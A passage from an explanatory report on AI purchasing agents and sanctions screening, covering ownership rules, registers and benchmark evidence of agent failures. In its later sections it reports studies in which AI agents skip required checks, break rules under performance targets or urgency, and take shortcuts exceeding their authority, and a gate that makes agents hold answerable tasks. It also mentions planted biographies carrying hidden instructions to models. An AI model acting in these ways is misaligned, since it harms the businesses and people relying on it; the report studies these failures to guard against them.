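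A model's threshold for accepting a match can also change as it works. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models verified records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to the same company. Only the number of verified records varied. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5 percent of records from other companies with similar names when it saw one verified record, and 24.5 percent when it saw sixteen. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the figure rose from zero to 22 percent.

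The extra records also helped the models recognise true matches, and Sonnet's recall rose from 11 to 71 percent. But in the six open-weight models, whose scores the researchers could read, the ability to rank true matches above false ones improved only slightly, and most of the change came from a lower threshold for declaring a match. Telling the models to look for evidence of a different company did not remove the effect, and in two of them it increased false matches.

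One mistake also made the next more likely. When Han and colleagues replaced one of four verified records with a record from the wrong company, Qwen2.5-32B accepted another record from the same wrong company in 55 percent of cases, up from 31 percent when all four records were correct.

Suppose the pump maker has bought from Zelvano Idraulica of Brescia for years and has sixteen invoices on file. An agent that reads the whole file to decide whether Jelvano is the same company may say yes too easily. It would then treat the Brescia firm's clean history as Jelvano's, and once Jelvano's first invoice was on file, the agent would be more likely to accept a second.

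Better identifying details can prevent this. The effect disappeared in Czech and Bulgarian records, where a single record with a full address was usually enough to identify the company. For weaker records, Han and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on examples with known answers. That requires access to the model's scores, which they could not get for the Claude models, so they asked each question three times and took the majority answer.

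### Matching on the details of a life

Language models can also use evidence that older software could not read, such as biographies and investigators' notes. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes how the organisation uses this kind of evidence to merge duplicate records in its database. Ordinary matching software proposes a pair of records, and one language model decides whether they are duplicates. A second model, acting as a senior reviewer, looks for reasons to doubt that decision. If the two models disagree, a person reviews the pair.

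In one case, two records of Chinese politicians had the same name in Chinese characters, birth month and ethnicity. The first model proposed merging them. The reviewer noticed that one record described a delegate to the national legislature from Ningxia and the other a delegate from Gansu. Each delegate represents a particular region, so the pair went to a person. In another case, the older software gave a similarity score of 0.97 to the records of two deputy councillors in Austria, one in Schlins and one in Schruns. The model correctly recognised that these are different villages.

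Details about a person's life can mislead a model too. OpenSanctions reports that models have treated a defence minister who later became prime minister as two people. The organisation gives each model written advice for the type of record it is comparing, such as a warning not to merge splinter groups of the IRA. It has not published error rates for the system, so these examples don't show how often the method fails. Two models can also make the same mistake, and because they agree, the pair of records would not go to a human reviewer.

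Some of the most detailed text about a person is also the least reliable. A bank's internal notes may contain rumours or insults about a customer, and a model could treat them as evidence of identity. Public text can be planted, and OpenSanctions expects that someone will eventually publish a biography containing hidden instructions to the models that read it. OpenSanctions relies mainly on official sources and links each detail to its source so that people can check a decision later.

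A purchasing agent is more exposed to planted text, because much of what it knows about a new supplier comes from the supplier's own website. If Jelvano's site denied any connection with Zhelvano Gidravlika, a model looking for conflicts between the two records might accept the denial as proof that they were different companies. The agent should give the denial no more weight than any other self-interested claim by a seller.

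## Listed owners behind unlisted companies

Tarvesk Trading, the reseller, is not on the US list, but its owner is, so a search for the company's name cannot reveal the problem. To learn whether the pump maker may buy from Tarvesk, the pump maker's agent must find out who owns Tarvesk, search the list for each owner and apply the right country's rule to the result.

### The 50 percent rule

OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) sets out the US rule. A company is blocked if one or more blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, "individually or in the aggregate", even if OFAC has not listed it. Buyers must work out the company's status and face strict civil liability if they get it wrong.

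"In the aggregate" means that the stakes of different blocked persons are added together. Suppose one listed person holds 30 percent of Tarvesk and another holds 25 percent. Together they own 55 percent, so Tarvesk is blocked even though neither has a majority.

"Indirectly" covers ownership through other companies. Suppose a listed man owns 50 percent of a firm called Velmar Holdings, which owns 50 percent of Tarvesk. The rule applies to one company at a time. Velmar is blocked because a blocked person owns half of it. Velmar then counts as a blocked person, so Tarvesk is blocked too. Multiplying the two shares would give 25 percent, which is below the threshold, and would wrongly clear Tarvesk.

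Multiplication can also make a company look blocked when it isn't. Suppose the man owns 40 percent of Velmar, Velmar owns 70 percent of Tarvesk, and he owns the other 30 percent of Tarvesk directly. His economic share of Tarvesk is 28 + 30 = 58 percent. But Velmar is not blocked, so its stake does not count, and the blocked share of Tarvesk is only 30 percent.

OFAC still advises caution with such a company. It may list the company later, and buying from the company could amount to buying indirectly from the blocked person. A few US programmes, including the one on Cuba, have broader rules that can block a company because of who controls it.

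### Working through a chain of owners

An agent with complete ownership records can apply the 50 percent rule in four steps:

1. List the supplier's owners and their percentages, then the owners of any companies among them, and continue until every chain ends in people.
2. Search the sanctions list for every person and company in the chain, and mark the listed ones as blocked.
3. For each company not yet marked, add up the percentages that marked owners hold directly. Mark the company if they total 50 or more.
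4. Repeat the third step until it marks no new companies. If the supplier is marked by then, it is blocked.

Ordinary software can do this arithmetic without error, but the result is only as good as the records. Suppose two listed people own 30 and 25 percent of Velmar, and Velmar owns 50 percent of Tarvesk. A single mistake anywhere in the chain can clear Tarvesk:

| What the agent's records contain | Blocked share of Velmar | Blocked share of Tarvesk | Result for Tarvesk |
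|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct information** | 55% | 50% | Blocked |
| **Second listed owner missed under a variant spelling** | 30% | 0% | Not blocked |
| **Second listed owner's stake entered as 15%** | 45% | 0% | Not blocked |
| **Velmar's stake in Tarvesk entered as 49%** | 55% | 49% | Not blocked |
| **No information on Velmar's owners** | Unknown | 0% or 50% | Unresolved |

In the second row, one missed match on a minority shareholder two levels above the supplier reduces the blocked share of Tarvesk from 50 percent to zero. The agent would report a clean result, with no sign that the result had been close.

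The last row is dangerous if software assumes that unidentified owners are not blocked. A safer method is to calculate two totals, one assuming that none of the unidentified owners are blocked and one assuming that all are. If listed people hold 20 percent of a company and unidentified owners hold another 25 percent, the blocked share is between 20 and 45 percent, so the company is not blocked under the rule. If unidentified owners hold 35 percent, the range is 20 to 55 percent, and the agent needs more information.

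### Transfers that exist only on paper

An agent that relies on accurate shareholder records can still miss a listed person who has given up shares in name only. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes how the Russian businessman Vladimir Potanin transferred Sentimare Enterprises, a Cypriot company, to four Liechtenstein foundations, each with one of his four minor children as its only beneficiary. The United States listed Potanin in December 2022 but did not list Sentimare and the foundations until June 2024. In the meantime, OFAC concluded that he had kept an interest in the foundations and stopped their funds from moving through US banks. An agent that added up formal shareholdings after the transfer would have calculated his stake as zero.

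OFAC's warning signs of a sham transfer include a price that makes no commercial sense, a new owner who is a relative or has no experience of the business, a needlessly complex structure, and a transfer shortly before or after the former owner was listed. Other signs are that the former owner remains involved or that the parties give evasive answers about that involvement. No single sign is decisive. OFAC recommends checking for them when there is information that a blocked person used to have an interest in the property, so an agent needs past shareholder records as well as current ones.

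IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, settled a case of this kind in December 2025. It had taken money from a sanctioned Russian oligarch and kept it invested for four years. According to OFAC, IPI's senior leaders knew he was the source of the money and had reason to know he ultimately made the investment decisions. The dispute was over whether he still had an interest in the money, not over anyone's identity.

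The law firm Davis Polk notes that the respondents in this case and similar ones had relied on legal advice based on the 50 percent rule. It argues that OFAC has eroded a bright-line test. Under the older guidance, a blocked person's ability to direct a company did not by itself block the company. OFAC now appears to weigh control and benefit as well whenever the warning signs are present. The firm adds that many of the signs have innocent explanations. Wealthy people often put assets in trust for their relatives, and an owner who honestly sells their whole stake because of sanctions will probably do so close to the listing date.

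These objections are reasonable, and they make an agent's job harder. The four-step calculation can show that a company is blocked, but it cannot clear a company whose former owner is on the list. Such dealings can be expensive. In June 2025, OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, $215,988,868 for knowingly managing a sanctioned oligarch's investment through his nephew and for failing to comply with a subpoena.

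### Control under EU law

Under EU law, control of a company matters as well as ownership. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2037* (2025) added definitions of both to the main rules on Russian asset freezes. Owning a company means having 50 percent or more of its proprietary rights, or a majority interest in it. A person can control a company without holding any shares, for example by having the right to appoint most of its board, exercising a dominant influence over it, having the right to use its assets, or guaranteeing its debts.

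According to DLA Piper (2024), the EU's guidance put the ownership threshold at "more than 50%" until a revision that summer lowered it to match the US rule. The EU now also adds together the stakes of different listed owners.

Two recent judgments show how much evidence the EU's Court of Justice expects. The first concerned EM System, a Lithuanian company exactly 50 percent owned by a Belarusian man. Two Lithuanian banks froze the company's accounts the day after the EU put him on its sanctions list in December 2020, according to the court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-84/24* (2026). The court held that a 50 percent stake creates a presumption that the listed person controls the company's funds. But the company must have a chance to prove otherwise, as Global Sanctions' *EU Court of Justice judgment on ownership and control* (2026) explains.

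The other case concerned Inter Rao Lietuva, an electricity importer in which a Russian energy company indirectly held 51 percent. Lithuania's financial crime service put the importer on a national list of companies under sanctioned control, reasoning that the Russian parent's main shareholders were indirectly state-owned and that President Putin therefore controlled the group. In September 2026 the court held that a "link" to a listed person is not enough. Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice judgment on national lists of entities* (2026) reports that authorities need "objective and sufficiently solid" evidence of ownership or control. The court accepted the nature of Russia's political system as context but not as sufficient proof, and left the Lithuanian court to decide whether Putin controlled the group.

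The same judgment allows member states to keep such national lists. Lithuania, France and Latvia publish theirs, so an agent can easily catch some companies that are missing from the EU's own list. The agent should not treat a company's absence from a national list as clearance.

### Control under UK law

Britain has a higher ownership threshold than the US and the EU, but a broad control test. The figures in this table come partly from HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026), which asked businesses how the control test works in practice:

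| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership threshold** | 50% or more | 50% or more | More than 50% |
| **Adds up different listed owners' stakes** | Yes | Yes | Not as a general rule |
| **Control without ownership** | Does not itself block a company under the 50 percent rule | Can be enough | Can be enough, even if unused |

A company therefore meets the US and EU ownership tests, but not the British one, if two listed shareholders own 30 and 25 percent of it or if one listed person owns exactly half. The British government is considering whether to adopt the US and EU approach on both points.

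A listed person also meets the UK test if they have the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or if it is reasonable to expect that they could, if they chose, get the company's affairs run according to their wishes. HM Treasury gives the example of a founder who transfers all his shares to three associates after being listed and resigns as director. Public filings show only the associates. But an earlier agreement still allows him to replace most of the directors whenever he likes, so the company is probably under his control even if he never uses that power.

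English judges have disagreed about how far this test reaches. In *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal observed that Putin could be considered to control two state-owned Russian banks, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK clarifies approach to sanctions 'ownership and control' test*. If a president controls every state body, sanctions on him could extend to a large part of his country's economy. The government responded within weeks with guidance on when a sanctioned official controls an organisation. Under this guidance, the government does not presume that a leader controls a company merely because of the country it is in.

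The High Court soon took a narrower view in *Litasco v Der Mond*, one of the rulings that Cleary Gottlieb's *The Control Test in the UK's Sanctions Framework* examines. A customer that owed money to Litasco, a trading subsidiary of the Russian oil company Lukoil, argued that Putin controlled Litasco. The judge held that the control test concerns influence a person already has, rather than influence they could acquire.

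Comsure's *Decoding the UK Sanction Ownership and Control Test* lists the four categories of control that another High Court judge set out in *Hellard v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024). A person may have a legal right to control a company, or may be "calling the shots" without one. The other two cover control that the person does not yet have but could obtain, by legal or practical means. A company register usually provides evidence only of the legal right.

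*Applying UK Sanctions to group structures* (Steinmetz, 2026) discusses a dispute between the fertiliser group EuroChem and the bank Société Générale, in which an English judge applied EU law. The judge presumed that a listed person who owns or controls a company also controls all its assets, including those of its subsidiaries. A party that disagrees must show that the listed person will not use or benefit from the money, for example because effective firewalls keep them away from it. Steinmetz thinks the same presumption may apply under British sanctions, but no court has confirmed it. The wording "owned or controlled" in the UK regulations suggests that majority ownership is enough even if the owner has lost control.

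The government has left the control test unchanged for now. According to OFSI's *Ownership and control*, its call for evidence drew 42 responses. Respondents said that control which is held but not used arises most often in Russian cases and with state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. Firms spend more on lawyers and senior review when they have little information.

An agent cannot calculate control the way it can calculate ownership. It can collect the relevant facts, such as board appointment rights and shareholder agreements, for someone with legal training to assess. Holding a payment during that assessment is relatively safe under British law, which protects a company from civil liability if it reasonably believed that sanctions required it to withhold the money.

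### The suspended rule on export affiliates

US export controls recently gained an ownership rule, but it is no longer in force. On 29 September 2025, the Commerce Department's BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which took effect immediately, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). Before then, an Entity List restriction generally applied only to the company named on the list. The new rule extended it to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies. It also counted stakes held by unlisted companies that were themselves restricted because of their owners (BIS, 2025), so restrictions passed down a chain of ownership much as they do under OFAC's rule.

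The rule also covered companies owned by parties on the Military End-User List and by certain parties on OFAC's main list, according to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends the Affiliates Rule, Lifting Restrictions on Restricted Party Affiliates* (2025). It had been in effect for about six weeks when the United States, after trade talks with China, suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. Digitimes' *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce. The rule will return after 10 January 2027 unless the government acts again.

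Suppose Velmar were on the Entity List and owned half of Tarvesk. During the suspension, Velmar's listing would not automatically restrict what the pump maker can send to Tarvesk. If the rule returns, emailing Tarvesk a controlled technical drawing could require a licence. An agent that cleared Tarvesk in December and saved the result could therefore break the law by sending the drawing in mid-January, even though nothing about either company had changed. The agent should also save the date of its decision and the rule it applied.

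### What ownership registers reveal and hide

An agent can look for owners in two kinds of register. Company registers record legal details such as the names of directors and, in some countries, shareholders. Beneficial ownership registers are meant to list the beneficial owners, but access to them has narrowed.

EU law used to require countries to open their beneficial ownership registers to everyone. In November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case brought against Luxembourg's register, because it interfered too seriously with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive instead grants access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists, campaign groups and anyone who is likely to do business with a company and wants to avoid a link to money laundering. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these access rules into national law. A manufacturer vetting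 a supplier may qualify, but it has to apply and show its interest before its agent can search.

The United States created a national database of beneficial owners under a 2021 law, but never opened it to the public. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting to it, so only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report. The pump maker's agent could not have searched the database, and if Tarvesk were a Delaware company, it would not have to report its owners.

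Britain's register is free to search online, but it doesn't always show whether the 50 percent rule applies to a company. It generally covers people with more than 25 percent of a company and reports their stakes in bands. Owners with 30 percent and 50 percent both appear as holding "more than 25% but not more than 50%", although under US law a listed person's 50 percent stake would block the company and a 30 percent stake alone would not. Three listed people with 20 percent each would also block the company, but stakes of that size would not normally put any of them on the register.

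Nominees and trusts can hide an owner with a stake of any size. A nominee holds shares on someone else's behalf, and the public record may show only the nominee. In a trust, the trustee is the legal owner and other people benefit. If the trustee can decide how much each beneficiary receives, no beneficiary has a fixed percentage to count towards ownership. Both arrangements have many lawful uses, so an agent should treat a nominee or trust as a gap in its information, not as evidence of wrongdoing.

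### How often corporate records disagree

Little data exists on how often ownership records are wrong. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) compares two official sources that publish the ultimate parent companies that US government suppliers report when they register. Among 248 suppliers listed with a parent other than themselves in both sources, 18.5 percent had substantively different parents in the two. Another 264 suppliers had a parent in only one source.

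Some of the differences arose because ownership had changed or a registration was out of date after a takeover. Others were errors, such as a record that listed an Australian subsidiary as the ultimate parent of the defence company Raytheon, and another that listed a moving company as the parent of 103 waste-management businesses. The 18.5 percent figure measures disagreement between two sources with a common origin, so it does not count errors that appear in both. It also does not directly measure the accuracy of foreign registers of beneficial owners. But it is high enough that an agent should look for a second source before relying on an ownership link.

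### Finding a parent with a different name

Gupta also tested whether software can identify which suppliers belong to the same corporate family. The benchmark uses 6.6 million contract records from the 2025 fiscal year and contains 13,716 genuine links between a supplier and its ultimate parent, plus three false pairs for each. Many links are easy because the two companies have the same name. In others, the names have nothing in common, as with HEICO Corp and its subsidiary Blue Aerospace LLC.

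Gupta tested the two steps separately. Seven candidate searches tried to pick out the right pairs from a list of 114,230 companies. Five matching methods then judged pairs that Gupta gave them directly:

| Names of the supplier and its parent | Links in the benchmark | Found by all candidate searches together | Recognised by the best matching method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical after cleaning** | 7,541 | 100% | 100% |
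| **At least one distinctive word in common** | 2,953 | 91.0% | 64.3% |
| **No distinctive word in common** | 3,222 | 6.8% | 4.7% |

For companies with unrelated names, 93.2 percent of the links never reached the matching step, so a better matching model could not recover them. Two of the searches look for shared words, so they could not find any of these links. But the searches based on short runs of letters, sound, address and embeddings also each found less than 3 percent of them.

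Adding addresses and phone numbers to the matching step did not help either. About 94 percent of the parents never received a government contract themselves, so the data has no address for them. Many are holding companies with little activity of their own.

Some of these difficult links might be false, because the records contain errors. Gupta checked 794 of the links against the subsidiary lists that US public companies file with the securities regulator, and confirmed 64.2 percent. When Gupta used a random parent's list instead, the rate was 0.16 percent. Most of the checked links are therefore real, and the true share is probably higher than 64.2 percent, because the filings can leave out minor subsidiaries.

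Searching more widely can also introduce false links. In a further test, Gupta's software grouped suppliers into whole families. Comparing every possible pair improved its F1 score on pairs from 32.2 to 39.4, but the share of families it reconstructed exactly fell from 16.6 to 14.9 percent. That drop is small enough to be chance, but a single false link can merge two unrelated families. In sanctions work, such a link could connect a whole group of innocent companies to a listed owner.

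The benchmark is a limited guide to sanctions screening because it covers only one country's contractors in one year. It also records only the ultimate parent, without percentages or the companies in between, so nobody could apply the 50 percent rule from this data alone. Gupta did not test whether language models can name a company's owner from their training data alone. A model trained on HEICO's filings may well identify HEICO as the parent of Blue Aerospace. An agent could use that answer as a lead, but it should confirm the link in a current filing because companies change hands.

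Gupta proposes using ownership filings to find candidates. A purchasing agent would look up the supplier's owners, then search the sanctions list for each of them.

### What an agent could learn about Tarvesk

Suppose the pump maker gives its agent access to several countries' company registers. The agent learns from Tarvesk's entry that Velmar Holdings acquired half of the shares nine days after the United States listed Zhelvano's owner, and that a local engineer who is on no list owns the other half. The agent then looks up Velmar. If Velmar's register is open and names the listed man as a 50 percent shareholder, the agent can establish that Tarvesk is blocked, provided it recognises his name and has enough other details to rule out a namesake.

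If Velmar's register does not disclose shareholders, the blocked share of Tarvesk could be zero or 50 percent. The agent can ask Tarvesk for a chart of its owners and check every name against the lists. But Tarvesk wants the order, and its chart may name a nominee. If a family trust holds Velmar's shares, the agent may learn the trustee's name but not who gives the trustee instructions. No register will show a private agreement like the one in the Treasury's example, or an informal understanding between relatives.

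The agent can still give the production manager a more useful answer than "no match" by reporting that Tarvesk and the engineer are not on the list, that it could not identify Velmar's owners, and that Velmar bought its stake days after a listing in the same trade. It does not know who is behind half of Tarvesk's shares, so it has no basis for marking the company clear.

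## How agents come to act on the wrong party

A purchasing agent deals with identity several times in one run. It has to notice that a piece of text is a name, find the record the name belongs to, screen the party, pay an account, and store or pass on what it learned. The pump maker's agent went wrong when it screened the party with one narrow search, but it could have gone wrong at any other step.

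Most of the evidence on these failures comes from tests, and few of the tests involve sanctions:

| Step | What can go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticing a name** | The agent takes a person's name for something else and never screens it | Observed in privacy tests, inferred for screening |
| **Choosing a record** | The agent picks a namesake's record | Observed in office tasks, inferred for payments |
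| **Screening** | The agent skips the check or ignores its result | Observed for copyright, inferred for sanctions |
| **Paying** | The account belongs to someone the agent did not screen | Inferred |
| **Passing results on** | One agent finds a hidden owner and the next never hears of it | Observed in simulated bank checks |
| **Reusing a stored result** | The agent relies on a note that is out of date | Observed for old prohibitions, inferred for old clearances |

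### Noticing that a piece of text is a name

An invoice may name the seller, a director, a freight company and the holder of the bank account, and any of them could be on a sanctions list. An agent that misses one of these names will not screen it. Similarly, Apple's older software never screened the name of an owner who was on a sanctions list.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) studied this ability because companies use language models to remove personal details from text. They collected more than 12,000 real personal names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. "Versache", for example, is one letter away from the fashion house Versace. They put the names into two-sentence passages that could describe either a person or a thing, then asked 12 models to pick out the personal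 details.

GPT-5 found 97 percent of popular American first names but only 72 percent of the ambiguous ones. The 12 models found between 59 and 87 percent of the ambiguous names. Names that resembled organisations were among the harder ones, and GPT-5 found 59 percent of them. The models tended to label people with these names as organisations, and they often left mineral-like names out of their answers.

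If an agent mistook a director for a company, it might still search for the name, but a search limited to the companies on a sanctions list would miss a person on it. If the agent left the name out, it would not search for it at all.

Pham and colleagues later tested two newer models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which did much better than the older ones and found 92 to 93 percent of the ambiguous names. People find such names hard too. In a survey that concentrated on names that models often got wrong, 204 untrained volunteers correctly classified about two-thirds of the ambiguous ones. The researchers chose the names and passages to be confusing, whereas an invoice usually labels the seller and the account holder. A purchasing agent is therefore more likely to overlook a name in the body of an email or a long contract than one in a labelled field.

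### Choosing a record

After noticing a name, an agent links it to one record, account or person, a step known as entity binding. If the production manager writes "pay Jelvano's invoice" and the agent selects Zelvano Idraulica in the supplier file, it has applied the right action to the wrong company.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers, such as emailing "Alex" when the company has more than one Alex. Five models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta attempted every task under six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs. Four methods required the model to act and differed only in which tools or candidate records it saw. The other two let it ask a question or hold off.

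No model chose the wrong tool in any run. Under the four methods that required action, however, the models acted on the wrong person or record in 24 to 26 percent of runs. Retrieving the candidate records for the model made no difference, since the rate was 26 percent with or without that help. The results varied greatly with the kind of task:

| What made the task difficult | Wrong-entity actions when the model had to act |
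|---|---|
| **Same or similar names** | 20% |
| **Same name in several systems** | 20% |
| **Several meetings that differ mainly in time or purpose** | 90–100% |
| **No way to tell which item the user meant** | 92–100% |
| **Similar customer accounts, near-duplicate records or document versions** | 0% |

The overall rate is a poor guide to purchasing because it depends on the mix of tasks. The method with no filtering or retrieval produced 78 wrong actions in 300 runs. The published rates imply that 65 of them came from the calendar tasks and from five tasks that had no right answer, where the researchers counted any action as wrong. The 20 percent rate for similar names is more relevant to an agent choosing between suppliers, but it is rough because the two categories with that rate contain only 13 tasks in total. The models made no mistakes on the customer-account tasks, which most resemble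 work with a supplier file.

### A gate that requires a clear winner

The two methods that allowed the model to hold off used a gate, which is a check between choosing an action and carrying it out. The agent gives each candidate record a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the user's words. It may act only if the best candidate meets two conditions:

- *s*(best) > τ, a minimum score.
- *s*(best) − *s*(runner-up) > δ, a minimum lead.

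Suppose the pump maker sets τ at 0.80 and δ at 0.20. If Jelvano's record scores 0.88 and Zelvano's 0.75, Jelvano passes the minimum score but leads by only 0.13, which is less than δ, so the agent asks the manager which company to pay. If the invoice also carries Jelvano's supplier number, the scores might be 0.97 and 0.40, and the agent can proceed. In their experiment, Suresh Babu and Indukuri used prompts instead of calculating such scores. The prompts told the models to compare the candidates and act only on a well-supported choice. One of the two methods also required the model to record its evidence.

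Both methods eliminated wrong-entity actions, but the models completed far fewer tasks:

| | Right action | Wrong entity | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No gate, model must act** | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| **Gate** | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| **Gate with recorded evidence** | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

In 300 runs, the simpler gate prevented 78 wrong actions but also 127 right ones. Only 25 of the runs had no right answer, so in about 180 of the runs they held, the models could have worked out the correct record from the information they had. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the gate caused no needless questions, but they looked for those only in unambiguous tasks, so they did not count a model as overcautious when it held a difficult but answerable task.

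The experiment may also overstate the need for the gate. The models without one could not ask questions, while an ordinary agent might have asked about some of the ambiguous requests unprompted. Each run consisted of a single decision, and none involved a payment. Whether a gate is worthwhile for a company depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Paying a listed party is worse than having to answer one question, but a manager who is asked about two out of every three orders may start approving them without reading.

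Requiring a minimum lead over the runner-up cannot help when the right record is missing. If the pump maker has never bought from Jelvano, its supplier file may contain Zelvano Idraulica and no other similar name. Zelvano could then score 0.85 and the runner-up 0.20, and the agent would accept the wrong company. This weakness is inferred from the rule, but purchasing often involves new suppliers, which are not yet in the file.

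### Skipping the check

An agent that has identified the supplier's record may still not screen it. Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) observed the same kind of omission with copyright in *Copyright-Bench*. They asked 11 models to choose a picture for a website, a T-shirt or a slide deck. Half of the pictures were free to use and the rest were under copyright. The two kinds looked alike, so a model could reliably tell them apart only by opening a file that stated each picture's legal status.

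When the request did not mention copyright, the models chose a protected picture in 38 to 50 percent of runs. The researchers examined 100 of the violations, and in about 45 the model had never opened the file. In about 25 others, it had opened the file and used the picture anyway. Some models assumed the user already had the rights because the picture was in the project folder. Others looked at so many pictures that they lost track of which were protected. A purchasing agent could assume that a colleague has screened every company in the supplier file, or lose track of an alert during a long search.

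Telling the models to respect copyright reduced violations to between 10 and 25 percent, so the pump maker's standing instruction about sanctions probably helped somewhat, and it did prompt the agent to search. But a model that screens properly can still misjudge the result, as the three models Huyut tested did for about 2 percent of listed people.

*EU-Agent-Bench* was an early attempt to measure unlawful conduct more generally. Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 harmless requests that an agent could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully, and expanded them to 600 by rewording. The requests covered data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection, but not sanctions. Seven models acted lawfully in 38 to 55 percent of the runs that counted. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, and adding the relevant legal text to its instructions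 made little difference.

The researchers designed every request to offer an unlawful option, so these figures do not mean that agents break the law in half of their ordinary work. They also examined only the model's first response and discarded runs in which it did not use the necessary tool, so stopping to ask a question did not count in a model's favor. In the worst category, only about 30 percent of runs remained.

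Newer models still break rules without being asked to. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, in simulated jobs such as managing investments and setting wages. When the models were given a performance goal but not asked to break any rules, they broke a rule in 10 to 30 percent of their actions. This test differs too much from *EU-Agent-Bench* to show whether models have improved, and neither test has a sanctions category.

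Ling and colleagues found that all eight models refused when a user asked them outright to exceed a limit on risky investments. When the models were given only a target for returns, two of them exceeded the same limit in more than 90 percent of their actions. Similarly, a manager's request to pay a sanctioned company would probably make an agent cautious, but a request for 400 shaft seals gives it no reason to think about sanctions.

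### Price, urgency and shortcuts

Agents may be more likely to skip a check that could rule out a good offer. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a test in which a purchasing bot had to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate, although uncertified ones were cheaper and faster. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the rule until its instructions described an audit as "unlikely but possible" and put the fine at $2,400. It then obeyed in 34 percent of runs. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so the information may have led the agent to weigh the fine against the savings instead of treating the certificate as a legal requirement. A company that tells its agent how rarely the authorities punish small breaches could cause the same effect.

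Pressure from colleagues can also lead agents to break rules. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models followed 94 to 99 percent of the applicable privacy, security and other rules when nobody pressed them. In a wider group of 12 models, the rate was between 18 and 52 percent when a senior person demanded urgent action. The rules did not include sanctions, and most of the models are now old. The pump maker's three-week deadline was also much milder than the pressure in the test.

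Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are safer. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that exceeded their authority. The more capable models took the shortcut more often, and frontier models did so in 43 to 61 percent of cases. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without required approvals, stronger models generally complied better. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalised violations, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7.

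The fines may explain part of the difference, since an agent in *Business Arena* lost money by ignoring the rules. In the pump maker's case, the agent had only the order to complete, and no fine would have come during the run. If its task had explicitly required compliance approval, a strong model might have treated getting it as part of the work.

### Paying an account

The account on a supplier's invoice may belong to someone other than the supplier. Businesses sometimes ask customers to pay a parent company, a lender or a collection agent. An agent that screened only the seller could clear it correctly and still pay a listed account holder. It could also screen Jelvano's website name and then pay an account in the name of Zhelvano Gidravlika without comparing the two. Both failures are inferred from how payments work, since the account determines who receives the money.

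Some designs for agent payments build the sanctions check into the payment itself. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) describes one for stablecoins. The buyer's agent signs an authorisation, and a separate compliance agent submits it to the blockchain, where a program checks the payment against sanctions and source-of-funds policies. If the payment passes every check, the money moves immediately and the system records an attestation of compliance alongside the transaction. If a requirement is still open, the agents can split the payment or hold money in escrow until they resolve it.

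This design improves on the pump maker's arrangement because a purchasing agent cannot skip a check that the payment has to pass. But the check still depends on data about who controls the receiving account. If that data does not connect Jelvano's digital wallet with Zhelvano, the payment will go through. Immediate settlement would leave no time to catch the error, and another agent might later take the attestation as proof that someone had established Jelvano's identity.

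### Losing a finding between agents

Companies often divide a job among several agents, each with its own tools. One might find suppliers, another research them and a third approve the payment. *Governance at the Boundary*, by Li and Wang (2026), tests this arrangement on bank customer checks and comes closer to the pump maker's problem than the other tests here. Its cases include an inexact sanctions match that the agent must freeze and escalate, a corporate customer with a hidden owner, and a customer who shares a name with a politically exposed person.

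Li and Wang ran 100 variants of these and other cases with two models, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4.1 mini, in three arrangements. They counted how often an important fact disappeared from the written summaries after one agent had discovered it. In cases where the fact had to pass through two handoffs, the results were:

| | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent does everything** | 0 of 16 facts lost | 0 of 27 |
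| **Three agents work in sequence** | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| **A coordinator assigns work to specialists** | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

A single agent makes no handoffs, so the top row is all zeros. In the bottom row, the coordinator's team with Qwen lost 8 of the 10 facts it found about hidden owners, so nobody screened those owners. It also lost 14 of 16 facts showing that a customer was not the politically exposed person, so the coordinator escalated innocent people.

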